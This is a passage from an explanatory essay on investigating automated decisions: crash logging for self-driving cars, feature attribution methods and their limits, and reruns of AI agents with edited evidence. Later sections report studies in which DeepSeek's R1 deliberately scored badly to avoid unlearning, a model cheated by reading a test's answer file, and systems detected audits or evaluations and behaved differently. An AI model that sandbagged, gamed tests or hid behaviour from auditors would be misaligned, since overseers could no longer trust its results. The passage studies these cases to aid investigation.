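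Developers can train an end-to-end driving network to also produce readable outputs, such as the colour of a traffic light. But the driving might not depend on those outputs. A car could correctly report a red light and drive through it anyway, and the log would not explain why.

This matters for NHTSA's inquiry into whether Tesla's software breaks traffic laws, which followed complaints of cars driving through red lights and into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla for a timeline of every incident with a confirmed or alleged crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline must cover how the software perceived and classified signals, signs and lane markings, whether it did so correctly, and what it planned to do. A modular system's log would more or less satisfy this request, but with an end-to-end system NHTSA would also need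 evidence that the classifications affected the driving.

Each module in a modular system may itself be a neural network, as opaque as any other, and information can be lost between modules. This happened in Tempe, where the software ignored Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it gave her a new label. An end-to-end network might have kept track of her movement, but if it had failed, the investigators would probably have learned less about why.

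### What investigators now obtain

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out, then drove past it. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car had sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the worker had replied "No". Nobody was hurt, and five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

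A log of only the car's sensors and movements would have shown it stopping correctly and then driving on for no apparent reason. The record of its exchange with the worker indicates that it probably drove on because the worker gave it a wrong answer. The record doesn't explain why the car needed the worker's input or why the worker made the mistake. The NTSB is still investigating.

NHTSA had already asked Waymo for data on similar incidents. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requires video from before and after each incident, including video of any remote assistance. Waymo must also supply a synchronised view of the car's planned path and the paths it predicted for other road users, and a brief explanation of the system's decision-making. If the video doesn't make the behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo must add views of whatever else influenced the decision.

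This goes well beyond what an ordinary crash recorder could provide. But Waymo has to judge what influenced the decision, so NHTSA partly depends on the company's own understanding of its software. Investigators can at least check the basic facts against footage from other sources. The Austin bus had its own cameras. When a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica later that month, causing minor injuries, NTSB investigators had video from a school surveillance camera as well as from the car (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026).

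Having a lot of data doesn't guarantee a successful fix. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that in November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

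Investigators also ask for companies' internal documents, because vehicle logs cannot show why engineers chose a design. In an inquiry into nine crashes in glare, fog or dust, NHTSA has asked for the communications and test records behind a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that the regulator also asked why Tesla had changed a warning about poor visibility from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes, but NHTSA notes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly.

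### Duties to keep records

US law does not require carmakers to record data about partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. The NTSB saw the consequences when it investigated two fatal 2024 crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system. In the Philadelphia crash, the car was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. Ford's optional speed assistant reads the limit from signs and maps and lets drivers set a speed up to 20 mph above it. By design, the car did not record whether the assistant was on or what limit it had detected. In March 2026, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars with partial automation to record when the system is available and engaged, what alerts it gives and any faults.

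UN rules, which the EU and many other countries apply, provide for two kinds of recorder. One, the event data recorder, stores data such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it does not record the car's location, information about the driver, or the date and time. This protects privacy but means investigators must match the data to other records themselves. A later EU text on the site also requires carmakers to protect the data against manipulation.

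The other kind, a data storage system for automated driving, mainly shows whether the person or the software was in control. Doherty (2021) quotes a more ambitious aim from a UN framework document: to help establish the cause of any crash. UN rules first required such recorders for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision. In June 2025 the UN forum on vehicle regulations endorsed broader guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). Under this guidance, the recorder should log timestamped events, such as when the automation switches on or off. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* adds that in a collision it should also store a continuous stretch of data on the vehicle's motion and sensors.

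In Tempe, the timestamped events alone would have shown that the operator took control 0.02 seconds before impact, but not how the software had labelled Herzberg. How much investigators can explain from a recorder therefore depends on which sensor data and intermediate outputs the final rules require it to store. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) gave the UK government technical advice on that choice. UN officials moved the guidance into a draft regulation on automated driving, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that they expected to settle the last two items before meetings in June 2026. They have agreed that courts and insurers may use the data to decide liability, though GlobalAutoRegs notes that this isn't the data's main purpose.

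Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run electricity supplies, to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are supposed to help companies spot risks and monitor how the systems are working. Cars and aircraft are largely exempt, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when writing rules for their AI safety components.

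Article 12 does not apply yet. Amendments in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For high-risk systems built into products, the law firm VdA gives the date as 2 August 2028.

A company could probably comply with Article 12 of the EU AI Act without being able to replay a decision. The article requires logs that make a system's functioning traceable to an appropriate degree, but for most systems it does not list what they must contain. It does not expressly require companies to store the random seed or the intermediate outputs, for example. Companies generally have to keep the logs for at least six months, but an injured person may not sue until well after that. Article 12 also gives that person no right to read the logs, and any right to an explanation has to come from elsewhere in the law.

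## Attributing a decision to its inputs

The Tempe log doesn't show what in the scene led Uber's software to label Elaine Herzberg a bicycle. Feature attribution methods address such questions by scoring each input's contribution to the output. For an image, engineers usually display the scores as a heatmap, with the most important pixels brightest.

If a model only adds up weighted inputs, each input's share of the result is easy to calculate. Suppose a braking score is the camera signal plus twice the radar signal, and the camera signal is 0.1 and the radar signal is 0.3. Radar then contributes 0.6 of the total of 0.7, and the camera contributes 0.1. In a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so there is no obvious way to divide up the result, and the four best-known methods each do it differently.

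### Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency measures how much the output would change if one input changed very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a model that only adds things up, in which the size of each pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A neural network isn't like that overall, but very close to any particular image it behaves almost as if it were. The weights of this local approximation are the network's gradient:

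saliency of pixel *i* = |∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ|

Here *S* is the score for a label such as "bicycle" and *x*ᵢ is the pixel's brightness. Training already uses the same calculus, so the calculation is quick and needs no new software. The heatmaps can also help locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues used them for this in a 2013 image contest and got 46.4% of the images wrong, compared with 29.9% for the winner, although they had never trained their network on object locations.

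Gradients can miss an input that matters a great deal. Take a model with a single input:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

The output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, then stays at 1 for any larger *x*. At *x* = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and *x* appears irrelevant even though it is the model's only input. In the invented van example, *x* could be the contrast at the edge of the shadow. Once the contrast is high enough to push the obstacle score to its maximum, a little more doesn't change the score, so the shadow disappears from the heatmap.

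### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by comparing the input with a baseline, which stands for the absence of information. For images they suggest a black picture. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the real input *x* and adds up the gradients on the way:

attribution of input *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

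In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is how much the output rose between *x* = 0 and *x* = 2. The attributions always add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

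The attribution depends heavily on the baseline. In the same example, a baseline of 1.5 instead of 0 gives an attribution of 0, because the curve is flat from 1.5 to 2. The formula also multiplies by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value, so a pixel that is black in both pictures gets 0 however much it affects the network's output. A black baseline would be a poor choice for the van, because the darkest part of the shadow would hardly show up in the heatmap even if it had caused the braking.

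Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method, integrated gradients, with axioms because they couldn't find an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. One axiom is that if changing a single input from its baseline value changes the output, that input must receive a nonzero attribution. Another is that two networks with identical outputs for every input must receive identical attributions. They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four sets of axioms that each uniquely identify the method.

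### LIME

Both gradient methods need access to the network's parameters, which an injured driver's expert witness may not have. LIME needs only the ability to run the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how it explains an image. A program divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, makes thousands of copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple model, *g*, that predicts the output by adding up a weight for each patch that is still visible. The fit makes this sum as small as possible:

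Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

For each altered copy *z*, *f*(*z*) is the real model's output and *g*(*z*) is the simple model's prediction. The factor π(*z*) is larger for copies that resemble the original, so that *g* is most accurate near the original. LIME also limits *g* to a few patches, such as ten, and their weights in *g* are the explanation.

To test whether LIME's explanations were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to text classifiers that used at most ten words for any one decision. They could therefore check each explanation against the words the classifier had used, and LIME found more than 90% of those words. This is better evidence than asking people whether an explanation looks convincing, but these classifiers were simple enough to understand without LIME. LIME can also explain an image classifier's decision only by pointing to patches of the image. Ribeiro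 and colleagues note that if a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no set of patches will reveal that reason.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a payout among players who had earned it together. Imagine the players joining one at a time. Each gets the amount by which the payout rises when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to models under the name SHAP, with inputs as the players and the output as the payout:

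φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that excludes input *i*. Here *n* is the number of inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* are present. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per input, only Shapley values have three properties. The numbers add up to the output, a missing input gets 0, and if the model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's number doesn't fall. LIME's usual settings can violate these properties, but Lundberg and Lee found weights π(*z*) with which LIME's procedure produces Shapley values.

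Now suppose a van has two sensors and brakes if either of them detects an obstacle. Both do, and the van brakes. If sensor A is added first, it changes the output from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. If B is added first, the reverse is true. Averaging over the two orders gives each sensor a Shapley value of 0.5. But disconnecting either sensor alone would have changed nothing, because the other would still have triggered the brakes. If a cause is something without which the van would not have braked, neither sensor was a cause by itself.

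A different van brakes only if both sensors detect an obstacle. Whichever sensor joins second adds 1, so each gets 0.5 again.

| The van brakes if | Only A detects | Only B detects | Both detect | Shapley values | Effect of disconnecting one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor detects an obstacle | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes | 0.5 and 0.5 | None |
| Both sensors detect an obstacle | Drives on | Drives on | Brakes | 0.5 and 0.5 | Van drives on |

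An engineer couldn't tell from the Shapley values whether repairing one faulty sensor would have prevented the crash. Shapley's aim was to divide credit fairly, and each sensor gets 0.5 in both vans because the sensors in each van play equal parts.

Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, but 200 have about 10⁶⁰, so calculating exact values for each step in a 200-step agent transcript is usually infeasible. Programs instead estimate the values from a sample of the subsets.

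Defining what it means for an input to be absent is harder, since most models can't run with an input missing. A common shortcut is to fill the gap with values from other examples, as if the inputs were independent. For a driving system, this could combine heavy rain with dry tarmac, and the explanation would then depend partly on how the model handles scenes that never occur. The alternative is to use only values that fit the inputs that are present. But this can give a large share of the credit for a decision to an input the model ignores, because that input tends to accompany one the model uses. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent.

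### Early tests, attacks and disagreements

By 2018 there were dozens of attribution methods, and people often judged them by whether the heatmaps looked right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that any method should pass if its heatmaps depend on what the model has learned. In one, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and checked whether the heatmap changed. In the other, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt". They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

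Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which works with a late layer of the network instead of individual pixels. Guided backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient method discards negative values along the way and produces much crisper pictures, but its heatmap of a bird barely changed even after the whole network had become random. Adebayo and colleagues compared it to an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a learned model. Nobody had noticed the problem by looking at the heatmaps because an outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the label "bird".

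With integrated gradients, the bird was still visible in the heatmap when the model's parameters were random, but the pattern of positive and negative values was unrelated to the original. Someone who looked at the picture without comparing the numbers might have missed the change.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images affected these results. If an image contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to that object, and then even a perfect method would produce similar heatmaps for both. They designed tasks in which the right heatmap was known and differed from what a random network would produce. In one task, each image showed two things side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed and highlighted the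 espresso. They concluded that its earlier failure may have come from the tasks. They agreed that nobody should use a method whose heatmaps don't depend on the model, but thought the sanity checks might be too weak to show which of the remaining methods is better.

Another worry was that companies could manipulate explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). Both methods run the model on altered copies that often look nothing like real data, so the researchers trained a detector to tell real cases from altered ones. The detector sent real cases to a model that decided purely by a sensitive attribute, such as race, and altered copies to a harmless model that used an irrelevant input. One of their datasets came from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The combined system discriminated against real defendants,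 yet LIME and SHAP mostly attributed its decisions to the irrelevant input. Volkswagen had similarly cheated on emissions tests with software that detected when a diesel car was being tested.

As a defence, *SHLIME* (2025) returns to the COMPAS experiment and tries combinations of LIME and SHAP that are harder to fool. But an auditor can't rule out that a company has prepared for the new combination too. It would be safer to compare the system's outputs on real cases that differ in race but are otherwise as similar as possible, because the attack relies on treating real cases and test cases differently.

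Even when nobody manipulates them, the methods often contradict each other. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists said they ran into this in their daily work. The same study compared six methods on four tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations ranked the inputs in the same order, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated.

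Attribution methods can disagree even on a simple model. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the 1, because it is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values give each input half. Although integrated gradients is their own method, they acknowledged that preferring one answer to the other was "somewhat subjective".

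One response has been to change the models. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so that developers can choose how much disagreement to accept. An investigator would then not have to pick between two heatmaps. But agreement wouldn't show that the heatmap is faithful, because two methods can miss the same thing.

### Two impossibility theorems

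Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, explained why better engineering is unlikely to fix some of these problems. They considered someone who wants to know how a model's output would change if one input moved within a certain range of its actual value. A rejected borrower might ask whether a higher income would raise or lower their score. A doctor might ask whether a hospital's watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis at all. In each case, the person has to choose between two possibilities using only the attributions.

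The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means, as described above, that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the (average) output for the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function.

There are also two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously and the baseline includes some values outside the range in question. The second is that the family of possible models can combine the behaviour in question, inside the range, with simple piecewise linear functions outside it, as ordinary neural networks of moderate size can.

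Bilodeau and colleagues then proved that, whatever rule the person uses to interpret the attributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting an effect when there is one, and specificity is the chance of reporting no effect when there is none. Both are calculated for the least favourable model in the family. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the attributions are not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

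The model *f* from earlier shows why. It has only one input, so any complete method must attribute to that input the whole difference between *f*(2) and *f*(0), which is 1. The attribution is also 1 for the straight line *x*/2, and for a model that rises from 0 to 1.5 at *x* = 1.5 and then falls to 1 at *x* = 2. If *x* increases slightly from 2, the output stays the same in the first model, rises in the second and falls in the third. The attribution is the same because it depends only on the outputs at the baseline and at the actual input, not on how the output changes between them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the actual input and any attribution, some model has both.

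At *x* = 2, the gradient of 0 poorly explains how the output got to 1, but it correctly describes the effect of a small change in *x*. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients are always correct for small enough changes, while SHAP and integrated gradients may not be.

The theorem is about the worst case, and the methods might work much better on a network trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested this on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They trained ten networks on each, and found the true answers by moving inputs up and down by as much as 10% of their range and running the networks again. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images. It was also impossible to know in advance which method would work on which dataset.

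Their paper ends more hopefully. Once someone has settled on a precise question, they can often answer it by running the model many times. To find out whether the watermark matters, for instance, they can try random values for its pixels and see whether the output ever moves by more than some threshold. If it does, the watermark matters. If it never does, they may have missed something, but the chance of this shrinks with every run. For a single input it is at most

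(1 − 2ε/*L*δ)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of runs, ε the threshold, δ the size of the range and *L* a limit on how steeply the output can change. Suppose that the threshold is 1%, the input can change by 5% and *L* is 1. One pixel then needs about five runs for a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect. A watermark of ten pixels needs roughly 20,000, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. That is still feasible for a computer, but it wouldn't be for every pixel in an image. Someone has to suspect the watermark first.

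The other theorem, from Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, concerns rankings of inputs by their overall importance to a model. It applies when inputs are correlated, as income and debt relative to income are in many loan applications. The theorem states that no ranking can then be all of the following:

- faithful, meaning that it puts the inputs in the same order as the model's own attributions
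- stable, meaning that it stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed
- complete, meaning that it decides which of any two inputs ranks higher (which has nothing to do with attributions adding up).

The proof is short. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, training can produce one model that relies more on income and another, equally good, that relies more on debt. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it has to put income first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the model that relies more on debt. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and when inputs are interchangeable, either order is equally likely after retraining.

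Their remedy is to give up completeness. They train 25 or more models, average the attributions and report two inputs as tied when the difference between them is too small to trust. They find that this brings reversals below 1%. This is sensible for a bank that wants to describe what matters in lending generally. It would be less useful for finding out why a particular van braked, because only one of the models was driving it. An investigator who has the original network needs an explanation that is faithful to that network, and doesn't need it to be stable across retrained models. But if the company has kept only a retrained version, the explanation may describe a model that relies on different inputs. Caraker and colleagues argue that attributions for single decisions are, on average, at least as unstable as overall rankings.

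Caraker and colleagues also use "faithful" in a weaker sense than it has elsewhere in the debate. They count a ranking as faithful if it matches the attributions, even if the attributions misrepresent what caused the output. They therefore address a different problem from Bilodeau and colleagues, whose theorem they misdescribe as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP satisfies both.

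### Using attributions to find faults

Defenders of attribution methods can accept both theorems and still point to faults the methods have exposed. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was standing in snow and no husky was. The model learned to detect snow instead. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snowy background, 3 trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

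A second example involved a fault that nobody had planted. A classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" was right 94% of the time on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On ordinary web pages about religion, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. Ribeiro and colleagues then asked people with no training in machine learning to cross out words in the explanations that seemed irrelevant. Each series of three rounds took about 11 minutes in total, and the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

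In each of these successes, a person saw a highlighted input, knew from general knowledge that it shouldn't matter, and could check the suspicion in another way, such as by trying the classifier on new photographs or web pages. Because the attribution only supplied a hypothesis to check, it could be useful without being reliable. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model.

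Attributions are much weaker evidence that a model is free of a fault than that it has one. LIME's highlighted snow gave the students good reason to worry, but a heatmap without snow wouldn't have ruled out a fault. The method might have used an unsuitable baseline, the fault might not be visible in patches, or the company might have built a system like the one in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. For the same reasons, a clean SHAP report isn't enough for a regulator to conclude that a lender ignores race.

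Anyone who relies on an attribution also needs to know how it was produced. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method relies on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The choices that matter include the baseline, what counts as an absent input, and which altered copies the program tried. If the van's maker sent the injured driver's lawyer a heatmap that highlighted the man on the verge but not the shadow, the lawyer should ask whether the baseline was a black image.

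The van's engineers are in a better position than the lawyer because they can treat the areas highlighted by the heatmap as possible causes and test them. If the heatmap highlights the edge of the shadow, they can paint the shadow out of the recorded images and run the network again to see whether it still brakes. Some researchers would rather avoid the problem by building models that people can interpret from the start, but a crash investigator has to work with whatever model the vehicle was using.

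## Re-running a decision with the evidence changed

When the van's engineers paint the shadow out of the recorded images and run the network again, they apply what lawyers call the "but for" test to find out whether the van would have braked but for the shadow.

The van's network gives almost exactly the same output whenever it receives the same images, so one rerun with the shadow and one without may be enough. A language model may act differently each time it is run on the same record, so investigators have to compare how often it takes the same action with and without a given fact. They do this by resampling, which means running the model repeatedly from a chosen point in the record, often with the evidence edited.

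### How to run the test

In an invented case, a water company leaves an agent in charge of a pumping station overnight. At step 12, the agent reads a maintenance note that a pressure sensor has been giving false readings. At step 40, the sensor's alarm goes off and the agent silences it. The pressure really is too high, and a water main bursts. To find out whether the agent would have silenced the alarm without the note, investigators could proceed as follows:

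1. Choose the decision point, which is where in the transcript the reruns will start. Here it is step 40, just after the alarm goes off.
2. Edit one piece of evidence. The investigators replace the maintenance note with an equally long one about repainting a door.
3. Run the agent many times from that point with the original transcript, and many times with the edited one.
4. Compare how often it silences the alarm in each.

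The starting point affects the result. Starting at step 40 keeps everything the agent did after step 12, including anything it did because of the note. Starting at step 12 lets the edit influence later steps, but the agent might then shut down the pump at step 20 and never face the alarm.

To re-run an agent's decision, investigators need to restore its surroundings. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI agents, says this takes at least the stored messages and snapshots of the file system, and suggests that a language model could simulate the replies of live websites. *Dream2Discern* (2026) replayed each agent's earlier actions and checked that the results matched the record before making an edit. Its 512 attempted edits to maths and coding transcripts produced 326 usable continuations.

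Suppose the agent silences the alarm in 40 of 50 runs with the note and in 36 of 50 without it. The rates are 80% and 72%, a difference of 8 points. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of this size in so few runs, so the investigators should calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range that will contain the true difference about 95% of the time:

difference ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂) = 0.08 ± 1.96 × √(0.0032 + 0.0040) ≈ 0.08 ± 0.17

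Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of runs. The interval goes from about −9 to 25 points, so the note may have made the agent much more likely to silence the alarm, made it slightly less likely to, or had no effect. A company that reported "no significant effect" would be telling the truth, but many readers would take it to mean that the note was irrelevant, which the test has not shown. If the true rates are 80% and 72%, the investigators need roughly 440 runs of each version for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero.

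Larger effects need far fewer runs. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the procedure. The system samples 30 responses to each of many prompts, and a language model looks for odd behaviour and tries 5 to 15 edits to find its cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigating model renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had misled it. An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2.

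To get clear-cut cases, Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate moved by at least 50 points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 or less. These thresholds are reasonable for building a dataset, but an accident investigator who used them would dismiss the maintenance note.

### When two causes are each enough

Suppose the station manager had also told the agent to ignore nuisance alarms until morning, and that either the note or this instruction would have been enough by itself to produce the decision. Removing only one of them doesn't change the decision, because the other is still there, so the but-for test counts neither as a cause. The test gives the same result when two sensors in a van both detect an obstacle and either one would have made it brake.

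In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl proposed an account of what they call actual causation to repair this problem. Their method first describes the situation with equations. The only equation needed here is that the agent silences the alarm if there is a note or an instruction. To test the note, we may then, within limits, set other facts to values they didn't really have and check whether the note makes a difference. Without the instruction, the agent silences the alarm only if there is a note, so the note is an actual cause. By the same reasoning, so is the instruction.

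Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) gives a stricter definition, which allows other facts to be held only at their actual values. Under this definition, the cause is the note and the instruction together, not either one alone. Under either definition, investigators have to rerun the decision with both facts removed.

The theory also helps when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suppose a van's radar triggers the brakes a tenth of a second before its camera would have. Without the radar, the van would still have braked. But Halpern and Pearl's method can hold fixed the fact that the camera did not trigger the brakes. The van then doesn't brake without the radar, so the radar, not the camera, was the cause.

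This answer depends on equations that represent which sensor triggered the brakes. If the log doesn't record this and the equations leave it out, the two sensors look the same. Halpern and Pearl accept that a fact can be a cause in one model and not in another closely related one. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), Halpern and Hitchcock accept that this makes judgments of actual causation partly subjective. Two expert witnesses could therefore apply the definition correctly and still disagree, and a court would need to see their equations to find out why.

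In real models, one cause of a decision can mask the effect of another. In *Why did my model do that?*, researchers had Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, improve an email asking investors for money. A file revealed that the company's main client was using its product for surveillance of ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content cut the rate to 35%, by far the largest effect of any single edit. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden cut it only to 59%, a change small enough to be chance. But after the researchers removed several other reasons for disclosure, the same move cut the rate from 19% to 3%.

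An investigator who changed one fact at a time would have concluded that the country was irrelevant. Testing every combination of changes is rarely feasible, so investigators have to guess which facts might mask each other's effects.

### Edits that change too little or too much

An edit can fail to change what the investigators meant to change. The same researchers gave DeepSeek's R1 model a maths test, along with a document warning that a model scoring above 50% would be made to unlearn its skills rather than be deployed. R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. The researchers suspected that it had misread the warning as a request to do badly, so they added a sentence explaining that they wanted to measure its maximum ability. The rate fell only to 34.9%, so a more sinister motive still seemed quite possible. But R1's reasoning traces showed it noticing the added sentence and finding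 reasons to disregard it. When the researchers rewrote the document more thoroughly, the rate fell to 4.2%.

An edit can also introduce something new. Another model often cheated at a number-guessing task by reading the answer from a file. When the researchers presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model's reasoning traces also mentioned puzzles with hidden tricks more often, and expecting a trick is a reason to look for the file. The lower stakes alone may therefore have reduced cheating by more than the observed 20.3 points, with the game framing offsetting part of the reduction. Karvonen and colleagues also found it hard to design an edit that isolates a single cause, and used language models to filter out edits that changed several things at once.

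In the pumping station case, the agent may have written "the sensor is faulty, as the note says" at step 13. If the investigators leave this in, the agent can still read about the fault. If they rewrite it, the agent may treat the new words as not its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted answers to harmless questions, such as whether a model preferred indie games or blockbusters, and presented them as the models' own. When the inserted answer contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's usual preference, the model identified it as not its own in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the method. It never made this claim about text it had written.

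Claude Opus 4.5 also often returned to its usual answer without identifying the words as foreign. This is worse for an investigator because the edited evidence would seem to have had little influence in a rerun, and nothing in the transcript would explain why. Untidy editing can also reveal that the text was changed. In some of the agent transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags, which Claude mentioned as a clue.

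A model may also suspect that the whole rerun is a test, and the evidence on whether this changes its behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which voicing the suspicion had little effect on open-weight models, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that training on information about safety tests may make models behave more safely even if they never mention a test. Searching the transcript for the word "test" is therefore not enough to rule out this effect.

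In the funding-email experiment, runs in which Kimi K2.5 voiced a suspicion had nearly the same results as the others. But a rerun of a real accident, with simulated websites and a clock stuck in March, may look more artificial than the original did. Rerunning the unedited transcript partly checks for this. If the agent never silences the alarm in 50 such runs, either it did something very unusual on the night of the accident or the rerun differs from the original in some important way.

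### From many runs to one decision

Suppose many more runs confirm that the agent silences the alarm 80% of the time with the note and 72% without it. The note has an effect, but the water company's customers want to know whether it caused the agent to silence the alarm on the night the main burst. The agent might have done so without the note.

The agent silences the alarm in 80 of 100 runs with the note and in 72 of 100 without it. So at least 8 of the 80 depended on the note, or 10%. The figure could be higher if the note also stopped the agent from silencing the alarm in some runs. But without the note, the agent leaves the alarm on in only 28 of 100 runs, so at most 28 of the 80 depended on it, or 35%. If nothing else distinguishes the night in question from the reruns, the chance that the note made the difference that night is between 10% and 35%. More reruns won't narrow this range,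 because nobody can observe the same run both with and without the note.

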